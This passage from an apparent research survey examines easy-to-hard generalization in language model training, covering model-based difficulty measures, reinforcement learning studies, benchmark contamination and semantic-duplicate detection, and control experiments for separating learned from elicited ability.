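| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 | ±4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5,870 | 132 | ±9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 12,032 | 4,359 | 1,203 | ±3 |
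| MATH | 1,324 | 4,437 | 132 | ±9 |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | 756 | 4,433 | 76 | ±11 |

The difficulty scores passed two checks. Two newer Qwen3 models, which weren't used to estimate the scores, did worse as the bins got harder. Refitting the Rasch model with a random quarter of the leaderboard's models left the order of the questions almost unchanged. But because a random quarter has the same mix of models as the whole, this second check can't show that the same questions would be hard for a later generation of models.

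Training helped most on bins close in difficulty to the training bin. The gains shrank as the gap grew, and some scores fell below the zero-shot baseline. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on the neighboring bins, but its performance dropped quickly from bin 5 upwards. Transfer from hard to easy was also limited. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered scores on easy questions. On ARC, training on any bin left scores almost unchanged. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well, while the Llama models showed no transfer for most bins.

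### Human and model difficulty barely agree

Kordi and colleagues also compared their scores with human measures, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The number of solution steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Answer length correlated with it at 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

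Individual questions show how large the disagreement can be. The hardest ARC bin includes a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Both Llama-3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. The easiest bin includes an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river. The hardest bin of MMLU-Pro includes a high-school question about the sample size for an opinion poll. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, and the ten options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so models may be getting the rounding wrong rather than the statistics.

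The correlations probably understate the agreement, because two of the benchmarks were missing many of their easier questions. The leaderboard uses only the level-5 problems from MATH, which are the hardest. If that removes most of the short, simple problems, little variation in difficulty remains for the number of steps to predict, and a correlation of −0.08 within level 5 is weak evidence about MATH as a whole. The ARC questions come from ARC-Challenge, the harder of ARC's two parts, while Hase and colleagues used both.

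Easy2Hard-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Ding and colleagues, draws on both human and model difficulty. According to Kordi and colleagues, it also estimates difficulty with IRT, but it uses the subset of language models whose ranking of the questions best matches the judgments of human annotators. The resulting scores are fine-grained but still reflect human judgments of difficulty. Its results on transfer were similar, with models doing best when training and test questions were equally difficult.

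### How far to trust the ten bins

In four of the six benchmarks, each bin has 76 to 132 questions, so a single result can easily be off by 9 points or more. The overall pattern across a benchmark's 90 combinations of training and test bin is more reliable than any single result, but less reliable than 90 independent results would be, because all results on a test bin use the same questions and the same zero-shot score for comparison. Kordi and colleagues report only one random seed, so we can't estimate how much a second training run would differ. They saw no consistent pattern in two smaller benchmarks, which had fewer than 55 questions per bin, and left them out of the main results.

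The training questions came from the benchmarks' public test sets, because the leaderboard has results only for those. Training on them was fair because no model was tested on the bin it had trained on. But it kept the training sets small and unequal in size, at about 76 questions for MuSR and 1,203 for MMLU-Pro. If a benchmark showed no transfer, the cause may be too little training data.

Sorting questions by failure rate also tends to put mislabeled ones in the hardest bins, because a wrong answer key marks every correct answer as a failure. Kordi and colleagues read samples from the hardest bins and found no systematic mislabeling. In GSM8K they found five wrong labels in the hardest bin, just under 4% of it. That would limit a perfect model to about 96% accuracy in the bin, which is too small an effect to explain the overall pattern. They give no counts for the other benchmarks.

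The length limit is a more serious concern. The evaluation stopped every answer at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which is short for a competition problem. An instruction-tuned model that writes long explanations may run out of space before it reaches the answer. Fine-tuning on concise solutions could raise its score by shortening its answers. The limit may therefore account for some of the measured gains on mathematics and some of the measured difficulty.

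### Does this contradict the 2024 result?

Kordi and colleagues say their results directly challenge the finding that easy training data is nearly as good as hard data, but the two studies are easier to reconcile than this suggests.

Human and model-based measures of difficulty sort questions differently. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions at each human level of difficulty were spread roughly evenly over the model-based bins. A training set of third- to fifth-grade questions therefore includes many that are hard for models, and an eighth-grade test includes many that are easy for them. If difficulty for models limits transfer, splitting questions by grade hardly tests that limit. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with their loss-based measure.

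The two studies also test different gaps in difficulty between training and test data. Hase and colleagues mostly compared two broad groups, while Kordi and colleagues compared bins up to nine steps apart. Both found that transfer weakened when the gap was large.

Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) compares easy training with hard training, so it can be near 100% even when neither adds much. Kordi and colleagues instead report the gain over no training, and would count such a case as almost no transfer. ARC may be an example, since SGR was near 100% in one study and training made almost no difference in the other. The newer results can't be converted into SGR because nobody trained and tested a model on the same bin, so there is no hard-trained score to compare with.

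Finally, the models differed in their earlier training. The main 2024 results are for a base model, which had only been pretrained and had much to gain from a few examples of how to answer. An instruction-tuned model has already had most of that benefit, and further fine-tuning can damage it. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model did significantly worse than zero-shot, so they had to replace those solutions with correct ones that the models had written themselves. Similar damage may explain some of the scores below the baseline on other benchmarks, but damage alone wouldn't explain why the losses grew with the gap in difficulty.

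The 2024 result is still useful for deciding which questions to label, but it doesn't imply that training on easy questions will make a capable model much better at hard ones.

### Easy and hard problems in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning studies mostly define difficulty by a model's own pass rate, because the pass rate affects how much the model can learn from a problem. Many of these studies use GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 3/8, so each success is 5/8 above it and each failure 3/8 below. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

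The studies define easy and hard very differently. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, call a problem easy if all eight attempts succeed, hard if all eight fail, and medium otherwise. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, separate problems that the model gets right less than 25% of the time from the rest. Qu and colleagues reserve "hard" for problems that the model almost never solves in as many as 128 attempts. A problem with a 10% pass rate would be on the hard side for Pikus and colleagues, hard or medium for Lu and colleagues depending on chance, and not hard for Qu and colleagues, since 128 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

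The best recent evidence for easy training is from Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. They trained models to act in five simulated environments and split the tasks in each by how well Qwen2.5-7B did over eight attempts. Their published scores on the hard tasks, for that same model, give the following SGRs:

| Environment | Untrained | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | SGR |
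|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA (answering with a search engine) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures range from 81% to 118%. Hard training raised the scores in the table by 17 to 73 points, so these ratios are much less fragile than most of those from 2024. Part of the gain probably comes from learning how each environment works, which is the same for its easy and hard tasks. When Xi and colleagues tested the trained 7-billion-parameter models in the other environments, average scores changed by −3 to +7 points, compared with gains of 15 to 65 points in the environment each model was trained in.

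Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, reach the opposite conclusion, that models trained on easy problems fail to generalize to harder ones. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels using a written rubric. Their evidence is that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on level 5 scored 94.5% on level 1, while one trained on level 1 scored only 52.0% on level 5. But before either kind of training, the model already scored 95.5% on level 1 and 52.0% on level 5. Neither kind of training helped on the other level, so the gap between the two scores shows only that level 5 is harder.

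Chen and colleagues' other test is too small to settle the matter. Its scores are multiples of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions per level and a margin of error of about ±15 points. On level 5, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 22.5%, the same model trained on level 1 scored 32.5%, and the one trained on level 5 scored 47.5%. That looks like partial upward transfer, contrary to the paper's claim. On a larger set of level-5 problems, however, the untrained model scored 43.5% and the one trained on level 1 scored 41.0%. Their results don't establish whether upward transfer happens.

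Better evidence against easy training comes from problems at the edge of what a model can do. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted MATH problems by a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy and trained copies of the model on different subsets. On three mathematics benchmarks, they measured the share of problems each copy solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on easy problems lowered this share by 1.8 to 4.7 points. Training on hard problems changed it by −0.9 to +1.1 points, mostly avoiding the loss but adding little. As training on hard problems continued, the model solved more and more of the problems that had been beyond it, but began to forget easy ones.

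Qu and colleagues tested whether skills from easier problems help a model get started on problems it almost never solves. They trained the model on 256 such problems mixed with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The model improved on the hard problems faster at first than when it trained on them alone, but it leveled off at a lower success rate. Mixing in problems with a 60% pass rate gave even worse results. They suggest that training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards, at the expense of the others. Giving the model the opening lines of a human solution to each hard problem did help, but that isn't an option for problems no person can solve. Because the easier problems were mixed with hard ones, the experiment doesn't directly show what training on easy problems alone would do.

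Describing the hard problems by their pass rates makes the results easier to reconcile. In Xi and colleagues' environments, the untrained model already scored between 10 and 48 on the hard tasks, and training on easy tasks made it far more reliable. None of these studies shows that training on easy tasks alone enables a model to solve problems it previously could not solve at all.

Some comparisons change more than difficulty. *Chart-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 10 complex questions about charts worked much better than training on more than 6,000 simple ones. The simple questions came from the PlotQA dataset and the complex ones from CharXiv. These datasets may also differ in the style and variety of their charts, so we can't attribute the result to difficulty alone. A fair comparison would use simple and complex sets of the same size from the same source.

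Difficulty can also stop mattering when the training signal doesn't depend on correct answers. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model rates every token. They trained students on either 25,000 problems that the teacher solved on all four attempts or 25,000 that it never solved, and final accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was nearly identical. Even training on grade-school problems gave over 80% of the usual gain. But the method needs a teacher that is already good at the hard problems, so it doesn't help people supervising the most capable model available.

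Hard data can make a model less robust to distribution shift. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision model on photographs, using ordinary supervised training and equal numbers of examples from each difficulty group. Training on hard photographs raised accuracy on similar photographs by 7 points but lowered it by 14 points on artistic renditions of the same kinds of objects. Training on easy photographs raised accuracy by 1 point on the photographs and 2 points on the artistic renditions. This result favors easy data, although it concerns a change of style, not an increase in difficulty.

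### Choosing a measure, the bins and the gap

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. Decide whether the test is about supervision or about ability. For supervision, use a human measure, preferably how often qualified people label the question correctly. For ability, use the pass rate of the model under test before training, or IRT scores from comparable models.

2. Collect pass rates with a generous length limit and enough attempts. Eight attempts can't distinguish a problem that the model never solves from one that it solves 10% of the time. With 64 attempts, a 10% problem has only about a 0.1% chance of looking impossible. Take the zero-shot baseline from new attempts.

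3. Check the split before training anything. Untrained accuracy should fall clearly from the easy group to the hard one. Read a sample of the hardest questions and remove those with wrong keys, ambiguous wording or answers that turn on rounding. Use the same source for both groups, so that topic and format don't change along with difficulty.

4. Let the number of questions set the number of bins. A margin of ±m on an accuracy near 50% takes about 0.96/m² questions, which is 384 for ±5 points. The hardest bin must also supply training questions for the hard-trained comparison. With 160 of those, each bin needs 544 questions. GSM8K's 1,319 test questions are then enough for two bins, while MMLU-Pro's 12,032 are enough for ten or even twenty.

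5. Test more than one gap, including a gap of zero, where the model trains and tests on different questions from the same hard bin. That provides the hard-trained score that Kordi and colleagues lack. Describe each gap by its effect on the untrained model. On the Rasch scale, for instance, a gap of 2 can take a model from 73% on the easy questions to 27% on the hard ones.

6. Keep the number of training examples and training steps the same at every gap.

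7. Repeat the main comparison with a measure of the other type. If easy training works when people define "hard" but not when models do, report both results and say which one bears on the purpose of the test.

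## Checking whether the hard answers were in the training data

If the answers to the hard questions were in a model's training data, its Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) can reach 100% even if it learned nothing from the easy examples.

### How memory alone produces an SGR of 100%

Suppose a model memorized the answers to 30% of the hard test questions during pretraining. Without examples, it gets half of those questions wrong, perhaps because the prompt doesn't make clear what form an answer should take. After fine-tuning on either easy or hard questions, it gets all of them right. On the other 70% of questions, it scores 40% with or without fine-tuning.

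| Hard questions | Share of test | Zero-shot | Easy-trained | Hard-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 30% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 43% | 58% | 58% |

SGR on the whole test is (58 − 43)/(58 − 43), or 100%. On the clean questions all three scores are the same, so there is no gain from training to recover and SGR is undefined. If the test has 443 hard questions, about 310 are clean. The 95% margin of error is then about 5.5 points on a single score and about 7.7 points on the difference between two independent scores, which is small enough to tell a gap of zero from a gap of 15 points.

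Memorized answers can also make a real but weak result look strong. Suppose hard training raises accuracy on the clean questions from 40% to 50%, while easy training raises it only to 42%, so SGR is 20%. On the whole test, which includes the memorized questions, accuracy is 43% before training, 59.4% after easy training and 65% after hard training, and SGR rises to about 75%.

Memorized answers distort SGR only when the model starts giving them after training. If it had given all of them zero-shot, they would have added 30 points to each of the three scores and canceled out of both differences, leaving SGR at 20%.

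A partial clean-up can be misleading too. If the experimenter in the first example removes two thirds of the memorized questions, the scores on the rest are about 41%, 47.5% and 47.5%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 6 but SGR stays at 100%, so it is better to track the gap than SGR.

### Is relevant training data a flaw?

Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination in their own tests. They point out that public training data wouldn't be enough to rule it out, because nobody has a reliable way to find test questions in a pretraining corpus. They recommend that later studies use test sets that are private or were collected after pretraining ended.

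Peter Hase later asked whether it is a problem if pretraining data contains information highly relevant to the test questions. There is a good case that it isn't. People who want a model's help with biology want it to have been trained on biology, and if a few easy examples bring out what it learned, then easy supervision has worked. Excluding test questions because the pretraining data covers relevant material would also rule out nearly every college exam question, since textbooks cover that material.

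The counterargument is that the hard test questions stand in for questions that nobody can grade, and often nobody has written down the answers to those. A model that does well on the test by recalling answers from its training data often couldn't do the same on the questions that matter.

These views are compatible if they apply to different material. A test can allow general knowledge of a field, which will usually be available for the real task, but should exclude a worked answer to the exact question, which won't be. The difficult cases are in between, where the training data contains a reworded version of the same problem or a different problem that needs the same trick.

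### Searching for shared text

Most developers look for shared wording. The usual filter removes training documents that share a long enough n-gram (a run of n consecutive words or tokens) with a test question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a recent family of open models, gives a typical procedure. Its developers indexed every 8-gram in the test questions, scanned all their training data for matches and extended each match token by token. They scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results, so matches for the other 190 may remain in the training data. They acknowledge that this method misses paraphrased and translated questions.

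An experimenter needs to know what share of the test questions is contaminated. Developers tend to report contamination as a share of training documents instead, which makes it look tiny. *FLUX* (2026) screened about 62 million documents, found 243 with benchmark text and called the rate negligible. But the matches included 29 questions from ARC-Challenge, which would be 2.5% of its test set of about 1,170 if they are distinct questions from that set. The corpus had only 60 billion tokens, while some recent models trained on 30 trillion.

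Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in the model's output. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of test problems and measured how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
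| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the last 40% of each question. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it got 2% right. This gap is strong evidence that the MATH-500 problems were in its training data. It also casts doubt on easy-to-hard studies that tested Qwen2.5 models on MATH, the source of the MATH-500 problems.

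The test works only if the missing part of each problem is long enough to be hard to guess. When Wu and colleagues showed the models 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly and Llama completed 10%, presumably because the last few words of a competition problem are easy to guess. Running the test on problems newer than the model shows how often it can complete them by guessing. The test detects only verbatim memory, so a model that trained on reworded versions of the problems can still pass.

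### Searching for the same problem in other words

A semantic duplicate is a training item that is worded differently from a test item but whose solution is enough to solve it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search for such duplicates. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data.

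They first turned every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test problem, they took up to 100 close matches from each of five training datasets. A language model then judged whether each match was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the matches the first one flagged.

One problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The search matched it with a training item where the task is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. These are the same problem if you count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, but the descriptions have little wording in common, so a filter that looks for shared wording could easily miss the match.

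The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the test problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every test problem in MBPP. They then ran published filters on these duplicates.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared run of 50 characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3 (shared 13-gram) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
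| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

If a filter removed 6.5% of the memorized questions in the worked example, the gap would shrink from 15 points to 14.3. The table may slightly understate how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already filtered their data and may have removed the duplicates that were easiest to catch. Still, the industry relies on these methods. Spiesberger and colleagues checked nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and every method that developers described compares text. Only Gemini 2.5's developers mention a semantic filter, and they don't explain it.

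The figures of 76% and 100% need careful interpretation because, in the researchers' own breakdown, 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP duplicates have a different problem statement and share only the algorithm. A student who saw that the binary string problem is about sums would get credit for insight, and a model arguably should too. MBPP also includes tasks like picking the even numbers out of a list, which we would expect a large collection of code to contain.

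Searching 100 matches per problem also gives the judge many chances to err. If it wrongly flagged 1% of non-duplicates, 63% of problems with no duplicates would get at least one false match (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The first judge flagged none of the 23 CodeForces pairs that the researchers had labeled unrelated, but a sample that small would probably miss a 1% error rate. The CodeForces figure therefore depends heavily on the second judge. The MBPP figure is more reliable, because about 40% of the closest matches there were duplicates. The check can also miss duplicates. The first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem is a special case of the training problem, and the search skipped 99% of the pretraining data.

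### What duplicates do to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much semantic duplicates raise scores. They used the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR, where the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty. They wrote four new versions of each of 125 mysteries and put these 500 stories into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. The table gives accuracy on the *other* 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

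| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points in all three models. Each gain is statistically significant, though the Olmo result is the weakest (p = 0.037). After five passes, Olmo's contaminated and clean versions were equally accurate, and more than half of the final gap arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, about what guessing would achieve.

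The researchers used four duplicates of each mystery per 10,000 examples, which they describe as the natural rate. They estimated this rate from MBPP, where duplicates are unusually common. They found only a few duplicates per problem for CodeForces and none for MuSR itself, so the rate is realistic for simple programming tasks but probably too high for harder material.

Deleting the affected questions would not remove these gains, because the models in the MuSR experiment improved even on questions with no duplicates. In the worked example, clean questions revealed the memorization because a memorized answer helps only with its own question. Spiesberger and colleagues call such an improvement shallow generalization if it extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

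The same effect can occur in an easy-to-hard test, since the easy training questions and hard test questions usually come from one benchmark. A model could learn from the easy questions how that benchmark's writers build their questions, and use this to answer the hard ones. One way to guard against this is to test on a control benchmark, which covers the same skill but comes from another source. Hase and colleagues did something similar when they trained on ARC and tested on MMLU, so a shared source can't explain the SGRs of 57% to 74% they found there.

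A control benchmark is useful only if it can show an improvement, and the ones Spiesberger and colleagues chose are poor. For MuSR they used True Detective, another set of mysteries. In an earlier experiment with more duplicates, Olmo's accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on MuSR but stayed around 28% on True Detective. Random guessing gets about 24% on True Detective, so Olmo could hardly do the task, and a real gain in detective skill might not have shown. Qwen3-8B did improve modestly on True Detective. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the control was ARC-Challenge, which tests school science. The researchers acknowledge these weaknesses and recommend a control on which the model scores well above chance.

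MBPP was an exception to the pattern. Training on semantic duplicates of half its problems raised accuracy on the other half from 46.4% to 53.6%. It also raised accuracy on the control, a separate set of Python tasks called HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Since HumanEval improved more than MBPP, the gains look like ordinary learning about programming. Training on exact duplicates raised accuracy on the duplicated problems by 17 points, but barely helped on the other half and didn't help on HumanEval.

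Similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers trained on the non-duplicate texts closest to the test items, scores on MuSR and MBPP hardly changed, and the score on ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%.

An experimenter can also easily check for duplicates between the easy training set and the hard test set. For example, 160 training questions and 443 test questions make 70,880 pairs, few enough for a language model to judge every one. A third-grade question and an eighth-grade question can test the same fact, and the experimenter should remove any such pair.

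### Does contamination favor easy or hard questions?

Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data. These duplicates could make a model look worse at generalizing by exaggerating the drop in performance from easy to hard problems, but they don't necessarily have that effect.

If a model would get a fraction p of a set of questions right without memorizing any answers, then memorizing the answers to a fraction m of them adds m × (1 − p) to its score. Memorization adds little on easy questions because the model would answer most of them correctly anyway. If the true accuracies are 80% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, memorizing the same fraction of each adds three times as many points to the hard score as to the easy one.

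| Memorized share | Easy score | Hard score | Apparent drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 40% of easy, 10% of hard | 88% | 46% | 42 points |
| 25% of both | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| 10% of easy, 40% of hard | 82% | 64% | 18 points |

With these accuracies, contamination exaggerates the drop only if the model has memorized a share of the easy questions more than three times as large as its share of the hard ones. If the shares are equal, contamination makes the model look better at generalizing than it is.

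SGR uses only scores on hard questions, so memorized easy *test* questions don't affect it. Memorized easy *training* questions can lower it, since a model learns less from questions it can already answer. Memorized hard questions can raise it, as in the worked example.

Duplicates are sometimes more common among the hard items. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error that Olmo's developers have since corrected. Among puzzles with grids of 4×4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. Anyone who tested whether Olmo's accuracy held up as the puzzles grew would have got a misleadingly good result. An experimenter should therefore estimate contamination separately for the easy and hard groups.

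### Private, recent and generated questions

Questions that weren't available during training are better evidence than any search. A private test set is the simplest kind, but it stays private only if everyone who handles it is careful. Testing a model through a company's website or API sends the company the questions, so running a downloaded model on one's own machines is safer. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, raised similar doubts about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Another drawback of a private set is that outsiders can't inspect it for bad questions or semantic duplicates.

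Selecting questions written after the model's training ended requires no discretion, and other people can verify the date. That date must be the end of the last training stage, which may be months after the end of pretraining, and the model must not have web access during the test. New questions can still be old ones in a different form. They may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score on a new test doesn't prove that the model memorized the old one. Wu and colleagues' completion test avoids this second problem because it doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. They also note that the Qwen models do well on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, so a model can be both contaminated and good at mathematics.

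Generating new questions gives the strongest protection against memorized answers. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. They used it to make 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. Even with only whole numbers and no brackets, there are about 10¹⁵ five-step expressions (101⁶ × 4⁵), so the chance that a particular one was in the training data is negligible.

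Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improves Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 even when the training rewards are random or wrong. Wu and colleagues reproduced this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but on their generated 5-step and 10-step problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Their explanation is that training on MATH-500 teaches the model the expected format, which lets it produce answers it had memorized, as in the worked example.

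The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't isolate it. The generated problems differ from MATH-500 in subject as well as in freshness, and the researchers scored them differently. MATH-500 answers earn 1 or 0, while an answer a to a generated problem with correct answer b earns

reward = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

(leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). This gives partial credit for close answers. One of their 5-step examples is 45² − (94/6)/((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81², which comes to about 8,586.0004. A model that ignores the middle term and answers 45² + 81² = 8,586 earns 0.9998. A rising reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is completing every step, and an easy-to-hard test with generated problems should give credit only for exact answers.

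Wu and colleagues trained and tested on problems of the same length, so they didn't measure easy-to-hard generalization. It could be measured with their generator by training models on 5-step problems and testing them on 10- and 20-step problems. Because the numbers are random, a model can't have memorized the answers, but it could still have memorized the method, since every model has seen plenty of arithmetic. Problems from one generator also share a style, so a model can learn the generator's patterns, as the models did with MuSR.

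### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics now has hard questions whose answers nobody knew when the model was trained. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents an internal model's new results on ten open problems, each with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day after running several independent proof checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

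Someone usually has to solve a fresh test question before anyone can mark it, but with Lean, a computer can mark a proof that no person has found or read. The marker must still check that the code proves the right theorem. The mathematics blog Xena (2026), in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The blog also covers the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result.

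An "open" problem must also have no solution anywhere the model could have seen. In October 2025, OpenAI faced a backlash after some of its researchers publicized mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5 (eWeek, *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*). The model had found existing solutions in the literature to problems that a website listed as open. Unpublished work can raise similar doubts, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

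The proofs of 2026 show that models can solve very hard problems without having memorized the answers. They are not evidence about training on easy problems, because nobody restricted these models to easy problems. There is also no success rate, and no comparison between a model trained on easy problems and one trained on hard problems. *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve. A person also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

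To test easy-to-hard generalization with open problems, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on school problems and another on research problems, then give both the same list of open problems, chosen in advance. The list would also have to be long, because with ten problems and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points.

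## Telling newly learned ability from ability the model already had

Fresh questions rule out memorized answers, but they don't show whether training taught the model a method or elicited one it already had. A model that trains on short arithmetic puzzles and then solves new, longer ones may have known the method since pretraining. Its score on the longer puzzles and its Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) can be the same as if it had learned the method from the short ones.

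### What elicitation counts against

Elicitation isn't evidence against robustness. An ability from pretraining may even be more robust than a newly learned one, because pretraining text is so varied. Elicitation only undermines the claim that the model *learned* a general method from the easy examples.

That claim still matters for predicting how a model will perform on new tasks. A model that learns general methods from easy examples should also be able to solve hard problems in a task it wasn't trained on. If the examples only bring out ability the model already had, they won't help with problems beyond that ability.

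### Four control arms

A control arm repeats the experiment with one ingredient of easy training removed. If the model does as well without that ingredient, the gain didn't depend on it.

| Control arm | What it removes | What an equally large gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trivially simple questions in the right format | Subject matter | The examples only showed how to answer |
| Random or wrong labels | Information about which answers are right | Training strengthened existing habits |
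| Unrelated training data | The task itself | Almost any training would have helped |
| Many attempts by the untrained model | Training | The model could already do it sometimes |

In the worked example, where the model scores 50% zero-shot and 58% after easy training, suppose training on trivially simple questions instead raises its score to 56%. Then only 2 of the 8 points gained depend on the content of the easy questions. With 443 hard questions, the margin of error on that 2-point difference is about 4.5 points, so the true difference could be zero.

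Hase and colleagues ran this arm for MMLU and StrategyQA with questions written by ChatGPT, such as what people use to wash dishes, with a broom, a shovel, soap and a hammer as the choices. The score on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the questions in the prompt, even though the format stayed the same. In three of four comparisons, the best kind of prompt was significantly better than the others. Picking the best kind after seeing the scores makes such a result more likely, but the result is still evidence that format isn't the whole explanation.

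It is also hard to reconcile with their suggestion that correct answers of any difficulty bring out the model's internal representation of truth. By that reasoning, the answer "soap" should work as well as any third-grade answer, because it is equally true. If it doesn't, elicitation depends at least partly on subject or difficulty.

Answer format can also distort the scores. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied models that had improved on general multiple-choice tests after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The programs that score such tests often look for the answer inside a box, a piece of typesetting code that mathematics training encourages. Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that also accepts answers in plain text. For four 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from format. When other language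 models read the answers instead, the share was 77%. In a 32-billion-parameter model with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, so researchers have to measure the effect for each model.

Learning to box answers can greatly inflate an SGR. Suppose the untrained model answers 60% of the hard questions correctly but boxes only half of those answers. Training on easy questions raises its accuracy on hard ones to 61%, and training on hard questions raises it to 64%, with every answer boxed in both cases. Scoring only boxed answers gives an SGR of (61 − 30)/(64 − 30), or 91%. Scoring all answers, boxed or not, gives (61 − 60)/(64 − 60), or 25%. Rescoring saved outputs requires no new training, so there is little reason to skip it.

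### Random and wrong rewards

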